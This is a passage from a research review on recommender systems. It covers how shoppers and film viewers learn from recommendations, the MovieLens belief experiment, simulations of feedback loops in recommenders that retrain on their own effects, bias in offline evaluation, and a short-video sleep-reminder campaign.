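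More surprisingly, recommending an unusually good camera can also harm shoppers. It draws some of them into searching among similar cameras, which lack whatever made the recommended one special, when they would have found something better in another part of the market. In the draft, recommending a camera better than similar ones could lower shoppers' welfare by up to 2.5%. The harm disappears if the camera is good enough, because shoppers then buy it. The published version also finds that unrepresentative recommendations can reduce welfare.

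This is another problem for the earlier proposal to judge a recommendation by how much it improves the next choice. A recommended product can be better than what the person would have looked at next and still leave her worse off in the end, because she draws wrong conclusions from it about similar products.

The draft also examines which pairs of cameras a site should show to help shoppers most. In the best pairs, the two cameras were unlike each other but each was similar to many others, so shoppers learned about a large part of the market from two examples. If neither camera was unusual for its specifications, shoppers' predicted utility was 9% higher with the best pair than with the worst. In the published version, the best recommendations for consumers also depend on competition between platforms.

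The size of these effects depends on the model, because the authors simulated the recommendations rather than observing real ones. As a next step, they suggest finding data in which recommendations or rankings actually varied.

### Learning or taste?

Suppose half of a delivery service's customers love Thai food, the other half love pizza, and all of them have known their own tastes for years, so they learn nothing about them from ordering. In the data, one Thai order still predicts another, and a model in which customers generalise across similar restaurants will predict their choices better than one that treats each restaurant separately.

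This is a serious problem for the Deliveroo model comparison, because the success of the Gaussian process shows that people choose restaurants similar to those they chose before, but can't by itself show that their beliefs changed. A fixed taste for certain kinds of restaurant doesn't explain why customers favoured restaurants with more varied ratings, but a lasting taste for unusual food might. Some people may also try new restaurants because they are tired of the old ones. A stronger test of generalisation would check whether a surprisingly bad Thai meal makes a customer less likely to try *other* Thai restaurants.

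The camera study comes closer to that test. Hodgson and Lewis compared each shopper's jumps with the same shopper's other jumps, so a general habit of making large jumps can't explain the result. Fixed tastes still could. A shopper who has always wanted a compact camera might click on a bulky one by accident, dislike it, and return to the compacts, making a large jump after an unpopular camera without learning anything. But she would usually have made a large jump to reach the bulky camera too, and Hodgson and Lewis found no link between how unpopular a camera was and the size of earlier jumps. Learning is therefore the better explanation.

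The 12% estimate is less certain. The draft assumes that all shoppers start with the same expectations, so someone who always wanted a large zoom is hard to distinguish from someone who discovered during her search that she wanted one. The authors acknowledge that differences in taste could explain some of the uncertainty they estimate. The version of the model without generalisation doesn't resolve this, because it also omits lasting differences in which specifications people like. If many shoppers already knew what they wanted, the true value of learning is probably lower.

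Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem by using products nobody has a prior taste for, such as the invented airlines in Khosravi and colleagues' experiment. The 305 participants made ten flights on each of ten routes and earned half a cent for every on-time flight.

When the airlines differed clearly and varied little between routes, participants chose the best one about 0.3 more times per ten flights with each new route. Over the whole experiment, that adds up to between two and three more good choices per route. When the airlines were closer together, the improvement was only about 0.1 per route. Practice at the task could explain some of this, but practice alone wouldn't explain why participants also tended to start a new route with the airline that had done well on their own earlier routes.

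Khosravi and colleagues also tested two other models. In one, people start every route from scratch. In the other, they carry over everything they have learned, including how sure they are of it. Neither fitted as well as the model in which people rely on one random draw from their beliefs. For example, someone who thinks Ascend is probably better than Summit, but isn't sure, usually starts the next route as if Ascend were definitely better on average, and occasionally as if Summit were. They carry over what they learned but lose much of their uncertainty about it. Two customers with identical experience can therefore behave quite differently, and a model of one average customer would not capture this difference.

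Participants in Morozov's laboratory experiment came closer to the ideal, and their searches closely matched those of a rational searcher whether the values of similar options were strongly or weakly correlated. They were shown in a simple way how strong the correlations were. The airline participants had to work out for themselves how much one route revealed about the next, which may be why they generalised more crudely. Film viewers and restaurant customers are usually in the same position as the airline participants, since nobody tells them how much one thriller or one curry reveals about another.

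## The MovieLens experiment: measuring beliefs before people watch

Aridor and colleagues ran a field experiment on MovieLens that asked people about their beliefs directly, whereas the studies of restaurant customers and camera shoppers inferred beliefs from choices. Participants predicted how much they would like films they hadn't seen, while the researchers randomly varied which films the site recommended. The experiment ran from 29 March to 31 October 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

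### Three sets of 250 films

A site recommends films it predicts a person will like, which that person is more likely to watch anyway, so comparing them with films it doesn't recommend would exaggerate the effect of recommendations. To avoid this, the researchers compared films with nearly the same predicted rating. For each participant, they listed the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and worked down the list three at a time, randomly assigning one film to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommended set. This gave each participant three sets of 250 films, with similar predicted ratings across the sets.

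| Set | Could a survey ask about the film? | Could the film appear in the top row? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Exposure-only | Yes | No |
| Recommended | Yes | Yes |

At most once a day, when a participant visited the site, a survey asked her about ten films, showing only their titles and posters. If she hadn't seen a film, she predicted her rating on the site's usual scale, up to five stars in half-star steps, and rated how sure she was on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the sureness rating into an uncertainty score from 0 to 1, so each step is worth 0.25.

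She then went to the home page, where all eight films in the top row came from her recommended set. The researchers added random noise to the predicted ratings before picking the eight, which varied the row between visits but kept it plausible. Participants watched no fewer films than users who had declined to take part, so the restricted recommendations apparently hadn't put them off.

The survey measured beliefs, but it also drew participants' attention to films. It told them nothing about quality, because it left out the predicted rating and didn't let them open a film's page. The gap between control and exposure-only films therefore measures the effect of exposure, and the gap between exposure-only and recommended films measures what a recommendation adds. To see whether beliefs changed, the researchers asked about four films again in the next survey. Two were from the recommended set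 and had appeared in the top row between the two surveys.

The design also removed algorithmic confounding. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the plan the researchers filed with a public registry, specified that the site would not use new information to update its recommendations of unseen films during the experiment, so retraining can't account for the results.

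The researchers approached 4,572 recent users of the site who were fairly keen on films, each having rated more than 100 but fewer than 3,000. Of these, 1,452 enrolled. They completed about four surveys each on average, not the 20 the researchers had aimed for, so there were far fewer chances to observe a participant's beliefs both before and after watching a film.

### Do people know what they expect?

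Participants earned nothing for accurate predictions, but they had no obvious reason to mislead a free site whose advice they used. The researchers could compare 402 predictions with the ratings participants gave after watching the films. On average, people liked the films about as much as they had expected.

Participants' uncertainty scores were informative too, since predictions they were completely sure of were off by about 0.3 stars on average and those they were least sure of by nearly 0.9. As one would expect, they were also surer about popular films and sequels. The check covers only films that people chose to watch, so it doesn't show how well they would have predicted their reactions to films they avoided.

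The researchers also measured the distance between films by comparing their MovieLens scores on 1,128 descriptive tags, so films with similar scores were close together. The three films closest to *John Wick* were two of its sequels and *The Equalizer*. Films in the same franchise were 0.15 apart on average, compared with 0.27 for other pairs.

### Recommended films got more viewers

MovieLens doesn't stream films, so the researchers couldn't observe viewing directly. Their loose measure counted a film as watched if a participant rated it during the experiment, even though she might have seen it years ago. Their strict measure counted a film only if she had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a recent viewing date.

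They also analysed two groups of films. The first included all 750 films for every participant, most of which never appeared in a survey or in the top row. The second included only triples in which at least one film did appear.

| Films compared | Measure of viewing | Share of control films watched | Added by exposure | Added further by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | Strict | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
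| All 750 | Loose | 0.7% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Triples with a film that appeared | Strict | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Triples with a film that appeared | Loose | 1.2% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

By the strict measure, participants watched 1.2% of control films, 1.4% of exposure-only films and 3.2% of recommended films in the triples with a film that appeared. The 1.8-point gap in the regression is between recommended and exposure-only films, although the paper's introduction describes it as the gap between recommended and control films. Across all 750 films, the average participant watched about four films from her recommended set and fewer than two from her control set, by the same measure.

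The effect of exposure was much larger by the loose measure, probably because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen long before. This makes the strict measure more credible. However, the comparison of triples may understate the effect of exposure. The site recommended eight films per visit, while the survey asked about fewer new ones, so many exposure-only films in these triples never appeared in a survey.

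Aridor and colleagues avoided this problem in a third comparison, which used only films that the surveys had asked about. Participants watched 1.5% of these films if the site hadn't recommended them, and a recommendation added 1.2 percentage points by either measure of viewing. This is the cleanest estimate of what recommendation adds to exposure. It is smaller than 1.8 points, but a recommendation still nearly doubled the chance that someone watched the film.

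The added effect may not come entirely from information, because a recommended film also appeared a second time, in a prominent place, with its trailer and synopsis one click away. Separating these influences would require another group of films shown in the top row with a neutral heading and no predicted rating. The balance between information and exposure may also differ on a streaming service, where someone who notices a film can start it at once. MovieLens users have to remember the film and find it elsewhere, which probably weakens the effect of mere exposure.

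### People watched what they felt sure about

Among films the site hadn't recommended, participants were more likely to watch those they expected to like. By the strict measure, each additional star of expected rating was associated with a chance of watching the film that was 1.0 percentage points higher. Going from complete certainty to the greatest uncertainty was associated with a chance 2.3 percentage points lower, equivalent to a drop of more than two stars in expected rating.

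Schulz and colleagues found the opposite for takeaway food, where customers trying somewhere new favoured the more uncertain restaurants. The film result has the advantage that participants reported their own uncertainty. The film result also supports the earlier simulation's assumption that viewers avoid films they are unsure about, or at least that they don't seek them out.

The result is still an association, as Aridor and colleagues acknowledge, although they consider it self-evident that beliefs affect choices. Their comparison accounts for differences between participants but not between films. People tend to be uncertain about obscure films, which may also be harder to find on a streaming service. If so, people would watch fewer of them regardless of how they felt about uncertainty.

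In the experiment, a recommendation raised viewing by about 2.4 points more for films participants were completely sure about than for those they were least sure about. If recommendations worked mainly by reducing uncertainty, one might expect the opposite. Perhaps a recommendation reassures people about an uncertain film but not enough to make them watch it. Or perhaps it often reminds them of a film they already wanted to see.

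### Beliefs moved only slightly

On average, recommending a film had no detectable effect on how uncertain participants were about it. Nor did it bring their expected rating detectably closer to the site's prediction on average. Both effects depended on how uncertain people were to begin with:

change in uncertainty = 0.017 − 0.034 × earlier uncertainty

change in distance from the site's prediction = 0.046 − 0.101 × earlier uncertainty

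When someone was as uncertain as possible about a film, a recommendation lowered her uncertainty by 0.017 and brought her expected rating 0.055 stars closer to the site's prediction, compared with similar films that the site didn't recommend. For a film she was completely sure about, the formulas imply small changes in the other direction, but the evidence for those is weak.

The pattern fits the theory, because information should matter most to people who lack it. But even in the most favourable case, the reduction in uncertainty is only 0.017, about a fifteenth of one step on the survey's scale. By comparison, participants' uncertainty was 0.073 lower for sequels than for other films of similar popularity, presumably because many knew the earlier films.

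By a rough calculation, these changes could explain only a small part of the extra viewing if they applied to every film. Based on the associations between beliefs and viewing, the reduction in uncertainty would add about 0.04 points (0.017 × 2.3) to the chance of watching a film. The change in expected rating would add about 0.06 points (0.055 × 1.0) if it was upward. Together they would add about 0.1 points, compared with the 1.2 points that a recommendation added.

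This doesn't rule out the informational explanation. A recommendation changed only about one viewing decision in 80, and someone whose mind it changed may have watched the film before the next survey, so the researchers had no second prediction from her. Large changes in belief about a few films could therefore explain the extra viewing even if beliefs about the rest hardly changed. Aridor and colleagues call their test conservative for a related reason. The survey answers are also imprecise, which would tend to hide any relationship between beliefs and viewing.

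Even these small changes may overstate what a commercial platform could achieve, since MovieLens users have little reason to distrust its predictions. The researchers suggest studying how much information is lost when a platform favours its own products.

### Looking a film up

Recommendations also led participants to look up more information about films. Among the films in the surveys, participants opened the details page for 1.2% of those the site hadn't recommended, and a recommendation raised that rate by 4.5 percentage points. Exposure alone had no effect. The researchers excluded visits in the half hour before a participant rated a film, since the participant had probably opened the page to enter the rating.

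Opening a film's page was associated with larger changes in belief than recommendation alone. Uncertainty was 0.055 lower in the next survey, and the expected rating was about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. Recommendations were randomly assigned, so the experiment shows that they cause page visits, but participants chose which pages to open. Those who opened a page may already have been reading reviews or asking friends about the film, which could also have changed their beliefs.

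Users were more likely to look up films they expected to like, by 1.3 points for each extra star they expected to give, but no more likely to look up films they were unsure about. Resolving doubts was therefore not their main reason for opening a film's page. In the camera model, by contrast, uncertainty makes a product more worth looking at. The difference may be that reading about a film resolves less uncertainty than inspecting a camera does.

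### Similar films and similar beliefs

Participants held similar beliefs about similar films, as they would if learning about one film also changed their beliefs about others like it. In 243,524 comparisons between pairs of films, expected ratings and uncertainty both differed more when the films were less similar. The comparisons accounted for differences in how generously people rated films and how well known the films were.

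The relationship was fairly weak in practical terms. Two films in the same franchise are about 0.115 closer together than two unrelated films. That difference corresponds to estimated gaps about 0.1 stars smaller in expected ratings and about 0.03 smaller in uncertainty scores. Lasting tastes could also explain the pattern, as they could for the restaurant orders.

Participants were less uncertain about a film if they had watched a similar one. Across about 18,000 predictions, each extra 0.01 of distance between a film and the closest one they had watched went with an uncertainty score about 0.03 higher. The same pattern held for the average distance to everything a participant had watched.

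This pattern would appear if people learned from similar films, but it could also arise without any learning. Suppose a viewer already knows a lot about thrillers from reviews and friends. She is sure about most thrillers, so she watches many of them, and the ones she hasn't watched are similar to ones she has. Her certainty came first and led to her viewing. The experiment's results make this plausible, since people watched the films they were surer about and were similarly sure about similar films.

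In their 2021 plan, Aridor and colleagues included a better test, which was to check whether a participant's uncertainty about a film *fell* after she watched a similar one. The 2022 paper reports only the comparison between films, using each participant's first prediction about each film. The reason may be that each person completed few surveys, since the planned test requires a prediction, then a viewing of a similar film, then a second prediction.

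The researchers found no spillover from recommendations, as participants were no surer about films that resembled those the site had recommended. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the one for films people had watched, though not a weak one. This result is unsurprising, since a recommendation barely changed average beliefs even about the recommended film. It also isn't evidence against the feedback loop. If people learn by watching, recommendations can cause learning only through the one or two films in every hundred that they get people to watch, and such a small effect would be very hard to detect in this comparison.

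### How much of the loop did the experiment test?

The opening section listed six links that evidence for the consumer-side loop would have to establish. The random assignment of films supports causal conclusions about only two of them.

| Link | Kind of evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation raises consumption by more than exposure does | Causal | How much is due to information, and how much to prominence and repetition |
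| People prefer goods with higher expected value and lower uncertainty | Association | Whether uncertainty itself puts people off |
| Recommendation changes beliefs about the good | Causal, but only where earlier uncertainty was high | How far the people who went on to watch the film changed their minds |
| People hold similar beliefs about similar goods | Association | Whether the similarity comes from learning |
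| Consuming a good reduces uncertainty about similar goods | Association | Whether people watched those films because they were already sure about them |
| People then consume similar goods because their beliefs have changed | None | Everything |

Aridor and colleagues call the evidence for spillovers suggestive. They inferred the last link from the others and did not track how a recommendation affected what people watched months later.

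We can use their estimates to guess at the size of the loop. Suppose all the associations are causal, and that when a participant watches one extra film, the distance from each of 20 unseen films to the closest film she has watched falls by 0.02. Her uncertainty about each of the 20 would fall by about 0.06, and her chance of watching it would rise by about 0.14 percentage points. Over the 20 films, that is about 0.03 extra films, or one for every 35 films that recommendations got her to watch.

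The first film of a kind could matter more for someone with little experience. If it reduced the distance to the closest watched film by 0.115, the difference between an unrelated film and one from the same franchise, the same calculation gives one extra film for every six. Neither figure estimates the real loop, because the number of nearby films is invented and the associations may not be causal. The figures also leave out changes in expected ratings. But they suggest that the loop could be negligible for an experienced viewer and substantial for a newcomer.

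The data might allow a direct test of the feedback loop. By chance, some participants had many films similar to *The Equalizer* in their recommended set, while others had few. If the loop works, then among participants with *The Equalizer* in their control set, those with more similar films in their recommended set should have watched it more often. Since each recommendation had only a small chance of leading to a viewing, the test would probably need many more participants to give a clear answer.

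### When control films benefit too

The consumer-side loop also creates a problem for the design. The researchers randomised films within each person and, according to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments in advance, assigned films one by one rather than in groups of similar films. A participant could therefore have *John Wick* in her recommended set and *The Equalizer* in her control set. If the site got her to watch *John Wick* and that made her confident enough to watch *The Equalizer*, the recommendation would have raised viewing of a control film.

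Suppose recommendations lead a participant to watch two extra films, and what she learns from those leads her to watch another 0.6 films, split equally between the three sets. Her recommended set gains 2.2 films and her control set gains 0.2. The difference is 2.0 films, but recommendations caused her to watch 2.6 more. The comparison correctly measures the direct effect but misses the spillovers, which cancel out because they add the same amount to both sets.

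Spillovers would not cancel out if they affected recommended and control films unequally. A participant might act on her new confidence mainly when she is shown a similar film, so spillovers would favour films in the recommended set. The comparison would then count part of the feedback loop as part of the direct effect. If spillovers went mainly to control films, the comparison would understate the direct effect.

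Limited time creates a problem in the opposite direction, because someone who watches two recommended films may skip two others she would otherwise have watched. The experiment shows that recommendations changed which films people watched, but comparing the sets can't show whether people watched more films overall.

Spillovers were probably small here because the participants were experienced and watched few extra films. They could matter more on a platform where people watch most of what it recommends. Researchers could reduce spillovers by assigning whole groups of similar films to each set. They could also capture the total effect by assigning different people to different recommender policies and following them for long enough.

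### The later versions and the belief dataset

The figures above come from the 2022 version of the paper. Aridor and colleagues changed its title and emphasis when they revised it in December 2024. In the original abstract, they stressed that recommendations reduce uncertainty about the goods people are least sure of and prompt people to look for more information. In the revised one, they compare the two mechanisms and conclude that information has a stronger influence than exposure. They add that recommendations shape beliefs and beliefs drive consumption "particularly among less experienced consumers". In June 2026, they issued the paper through the Centre for Economic Policy Research with almost the same abstract.

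A learning model would predict the larger effect on less experienced users, because someone who has seen a few films of a kind has more to learn from a prediction than someone who has seen dozens. The participants were therefore unusually hard to influence in this way, since even the less experienced among them had rated more than 100 films. Newcomers, whom the experiment excluded, might respond more strongly.

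*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger, public dataset of beliefs that the researchers collected after the experiment, from March 2023 to May 2024. They moved the questions from a separate survey to the second row of the home page because they thought the survey was too demanding for users to keep completing. Each user saw eight films there and could answer or ignore the questions. As in the experiment, people who hadn't seen a film gave an expected rating and said how sure they were.

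Three of the eight films were chosen at random from a pool that the researchers renewed each month. Four more came from the system's top 100 predictions for the user, so that some would also be recommended to them, and one was a recent release. The pool began at about 10,000 films, but this left too few answers per film, so the researchers cut it to about 1,100 in July 2023. Most of the pool consisted of popular and highly rated films, and only about one film in twenty was picked at random within its genre. The dataset is therefore weakest on obscure films, which people probably have the most to learn about.

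Besides the answers, the dataset contains the users' ratings and a full log of the recommendations they saw. It also records when someone ignored a question. People may answer more readily about films that interest them, and researchers can use the ignored questions to measure this selection.

A platform could use data like these to begin estimating the marginal value of its recommendations. For studying the consumer-side loop, the data are useful mainly because the record is longer. The same film could come up twice within three months, so some users may have made a prediction about *The Equalizer*, watched *John Wick*, and then made a second prediction about *The Equalizer*. The 2022 paper lacks this before-and-after comparison.

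Aridor and colleagues left the site's recommendations unchanged while they collected the dataset. Users watched *John Wick* because they chose it themselves or because the ordinary algorithm recommended it, and in either case their interest in thrillers may have been growing. The dataset could show that uncertainty falls after people watch a similar film, which would rule out that they had been sure all along. To show that watching the film caused the drop, researchers would still need to randomize the recommendations, as they did in 2021, and collect beliefs from the same people more often.

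## A simulated recommender that retrains on its own effects

The MovieLens experiment excluded retraining. Chaney and colleagues did the reverse, with a simulation in which only the recommender learns.

### How a simulated user chooses

Each item has a fixed utility to each user, from 0 to 1, that depends on how well the item's attributes fit the user's tastes. This utility corresponds to match value. Users know 98% of it in advance on average, while the recommender has to infer it from their choices.

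In every round, each user picks one item she hasn't had before, choosing the one with the highest score:

score = known utility × (position in the list)^−0.8

Chaney and colleagues chose the exponent to approximate how clicks decline with position in a real list. An item in second place gets 57% of the score it would get in first place, and an item in tenth place gets 16%. A user will therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if it is worth more than six times as much to her.

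These users need very little information, because they would choose almost perfectly without a recommender if they paid equal attention to the whole list. The recommender influences them only through the position of items in the list, so its effect comes almost entirely from exposure.

### Training once and retraining every round

The simulation has 100 users and adds ten new items in each round. With *single training*, users choose from randomly ordered new items for 50 rounds, the recommender trains once on those choices, and users then choose for another 50 rounds. With *repeated training*, the random period lasts ten rounds, and the recommender then retrains in each of the next 90 rounds on all choices so far. In both cases, Chaney and colleagues kept mixing new items into users' lists to represent what people find outside the recommender.

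As in the film simulation, they measured how alike two users were by the overlap between the items each had chosen. They first paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, then repeated the comparison with random pairs. They subtracted from each overlap the overlap that the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items. The table shows the results for random pairs under repeated training.

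| Recommender | How it ranks items | How alike users became |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | By how many users have chosen them | Most alike |
| Matrix factorisation | By fitting a short list of numbers to each user and item | Less than with popularity |
| Social filtering | By what a user's contacts have chosen | About the same as with matrix factorisation |
| Content filtering | By comparing items' attributes with tastes inferred from past choices | Least of these four, but more than ideal |
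| Random | In random order | No more than ideal |
| Ideal | By each user's true utility | The benchmark |

When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than ideal and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, this excess similarity kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without a corresponding increase in utility. Chaney and colleagues plot these differences but don't give numbers for them in the text.

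They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally users' choices were spread across items. It is 0 if every item is equally popular and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all the choices. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users similar to each other by about the same amount, but matrix factorisation concentrated choices on fewer items.

The paper's title says that confounding "decreases utility", but that is relative to a recommender that knows everyone's true tastes, so it doesn't mean that users would be better off with no recommender. Chaney and colleagues also found that users with lower utility tended to make choices more like their nearest neighbour's. The similarity could have harmed them, or people with unusual tastes could be hard to model and so both get poor recommendations and end up with someone else's choices.

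### Why retraining makes users more alike

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, explain the process with two viewers. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. Suppose that in each round both see one new film of each genre, that they know exactly what each film is worth to them, and that the platform happens to list drama first, horror second and science fiction third. With some invented values, the choice rule gives these scores:

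| | Drama | Horror | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the horror fan | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Worth to the science fiction fan | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight of list position | 1 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Horror fan's score | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Science fiction fan's score | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

1. Both viewers choose the drama, although each would have enjoyed a film from her favourite genre more.
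2. The platform records two drama choices. If it ignores list position, the viewers appear to have the same taste.
3. It retrains and again lists drama first for both, this time because of the data. Both choose drama again.
4. Each round adds to the evidence that they prefer drama. Horror and science fiction stay too low on the list for either viewer to choose them, so the platform never gets the data that would correct its mistake.

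The two viewers now make identical choices, whereas with ideal recommendations their choices would not overlap at all. Each also loses 0.3 in utility every round. Their extra similarity brings no benefit because it comes from the order of the list rather than shared taste.

If the platform had shuffled the list, the horror fan and the science fiction fan would each have chosen their favorite genre in four of the six possible orders. A platform that trained once on those choices could tell the two viewers apart. It might still make mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't end up in its training data.

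The drama also benefits from the items shown beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes *overexposure*, where the platform shows some items more often than others, from *competition*, where some items tend to appear beside more popular or less popular alternatives. Models that account for the options a person was choosing between can reduce both biases.

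### Why a test on logged data rewards imitation

Suppose a researcher compares two new recommenders by hiding some of the choices in the platform's records and checking how highly each recommender ranks them. The hidden choices are all dramas, so a recommender that lists drama first does well. One that lists horror first for the horror fan does badly, even though the fan would prefer it, because the old recommender never put a horror film at the top of her list.

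The test therefore partly measures how closely a new recommender imitates the old one. Chaney and colleagues warn that MovieLens data probably favours methods that predict a person's choices from other people's choices, because MovieLens uses these methods. Data from Douban, a Chinese service that displays popularity, probably favours recommenders that take popularity into account.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that a very small minority of heavily promoted items could distort offline tests of recommenders. One recommender could beat another on most of the data but lose when the test included those few items. The researchers therefore grouped the records by how likely the old system was to have shown each item, and accounted for the groups when comparing recommenders. The measure of agreement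 with rankings from tests in which users had seen random items improved by 14% on a Yahoo! dataset and by 40% on the Coat dataset.

Another correction is to weight each record by the inverse of the probability that the platform would show the item. If the platform had a one in ten chance of showing a viewer a horror film, her response to it counts ten times. This removes the bias on average, but a few heavily weighted records can change the result substantially, and weighting can't correct for items the platform never showed.

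*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting conflict for companies. A company may need to show customers a broad range of items to evaluate policies it hasn't thought of yet, but it also wants those customers to have a good experience. Weights that correct for which items the old policy selected may also leave the bias from where those items appeared on the screen, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025). In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the recommender has influence only through the position of items.

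Tests on logged data can be badly wrong in practice. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked 97 recommender configurations twice, first using ordinary MovieLens ratings and then using a much fuller set of judgements from 51 users, who had said how interested they were in films suggested by several algorithms.

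The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the top ten films in each list, the best test on logged data reached only 0.29, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs of recommenders, where guessing would give 50%. For the top 100 films, it reached 0.43, or agreement on about 71% of pairs.

Confounding is only one possible reason for the poor agreement. Others are that most people rate few films, and that wanting to watch a film isn't the same as rating it highly afterwards. Whatever the reason, the study shows that a small lead in a test on logged data is weak evidence that users would prefer the winner.

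### Does the result hold up?

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues with a general-purpose simulator. They ran it 400 times for each recommender, compared with ten times in the original, and got the same overall pattern. Users became only mildly more alike when the recommender was trained once, but much more alike when it was trained repeatedly. The random recommender stayed close to the ideal one.

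Lucherini and colleagues worked from the published description without the original code and found it ambiguous in places, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first round. They tried many versions and kept the one that came closest to the original results, so the replication is not fully independent. They reported only how alike users became, so they didn't replicate the findings about utility or concentration.

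Krauth and colleagues raise the more serious problem that comparing a recommender trained once with one that keeps retraining doesn't isolate the effect of training on data the recommender has influenced, because the one that retrains also has more data and can recommend newer items. They therefore compared two copies of the same matrix factorisation model, both retrained every round. One learned from users' responses to its own recommendations, and the other from their responses to randomly chosen items.

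In a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, the model that learned from its own recommendations gave users more similar lists than the model that learned from random items, as the theory predicts. The opposite happened in a reconstruction of the environment that Chaney and colleagues had used, so the feedback loop seems to have reduced similarity there. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than feedback.

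This doesn't directly contradict the original finding, because Krauth and colleagues compared the items the platform recommended, while Chaney and colleagues compared the items users chose. But it means the original experiment can't show that influenced data caused the increase in similarity. The evidence that feedback harms predictions is stronger. In both environments, weighting the data to correct for the loop made predictions more accurate, and learning from random items usually improved them further.

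The size of the effect also depends on the market. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders, starting from real Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music service Last.fm. The simulations vary how often users follow recommendations, from never to always.

On the Amazon data, the overlap between users more than doubled across that range for three of the recommenders. For one of these, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95. On the Last.fm data, the overlap rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it. The Last.fm data had far more items and fewer users, which limited how much users could converge. These comparisons measure the effect of following a recommender that retrains, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from retraining.

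The same study shows how a static comparison can mislead. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), which used only the Amazon data, concluded that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more diverse. The 2026 study again found that users who followed recommendations more often generally ended up with more diverse consumption, especially on Last.fm. But when the researchers tracked users over time, diversity fell at every rate of following recommendations.

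Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the fall to the feedback loop. However, they also tested a rate of zero, at which users ignore the recommender. Part of the fall must therefore come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. Of the options these users consider, 40% are things they have often bought.

This doesn't settle whether greater similarity leaves people worse off. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on past consumption led users to items further from their favourite genres than they would have chosen alone, but the items were of much higher quality and users were better off overall. All users in that simulation agree on quality, so other people's choices are a useful guide. They are less useful in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where an item's value depends only on personal taste.

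### Users who never learn

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, a user who has chosen 30 dramas is no better at judging the next one. The film viewer in the other simulation does learn, but her recommender doesn't retrain, so neither simulation shows what happens when users learn and the recommender retrains at the same time.

The results can't simply be added together either. Suppose the horror fan starts out unsure about all three genres and dislikes uncertainty. The platform keeps listing drama first, so she watches dramas, becomes surer of what they are like, and may then choose drama even from a shuffled list. Shuffling would remove the platform's influence on what she sees today but not on what she has come to believe, so the platform's estimate of her taste would still reflect those beliefs. But if the dramas disappoint her enough, she will skip them and choose horror from further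 down the list, which would give the platform the data it was missing.

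## A sleep-reminder campaign that changed a video feed

In the film example, the platform never discovered that one viewer loved horror, because it never put a horror film high enough on her list. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that a real platform had a similar gap in its knowledge of viewers. They studied a campaign that urged people to stop watching videos and go to bed. It increased late-night viewing, and the increase was still visible eight weeks after the campaign ended.

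### One reminder per person

The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform earns money from advertising and from commissions on products and virtual gifts, so its revenue depends on how much people use it. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app. Each video fills the screen and starts automatically, and users have to swipe to dismiss it, so they can't overlook a recommendation as they might on MovieLens.

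For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded videos of under 30 seconds in which they told viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users by changing how it ranked them:

score = usual score + *b*

The usual score depends on the user's past behaviour, the video, and circumstances such as the time of day. The platform added the bonus *b* only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one reminder. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it.

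Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who had used the app on the first day, half from the campaign group and half from the control group. In the campaign group, 18.5% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, where the ordinary ranking occasionally selected one. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. Among these people, the campaign and control groups were equally likely to receive a reminder and used the app equally, which suggests that the promotion worked as designed.

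### More viewing, for weeks

In the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher, which is a little over two minutes a day for a typical user. The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly analysis gives slightly lower figures for the campaign week.

| | Campaign week | Weeks 1 to 6 afterwards | Week 7 | Week 8 |
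|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +4.4% to +6.9% | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.8% to +1.0% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

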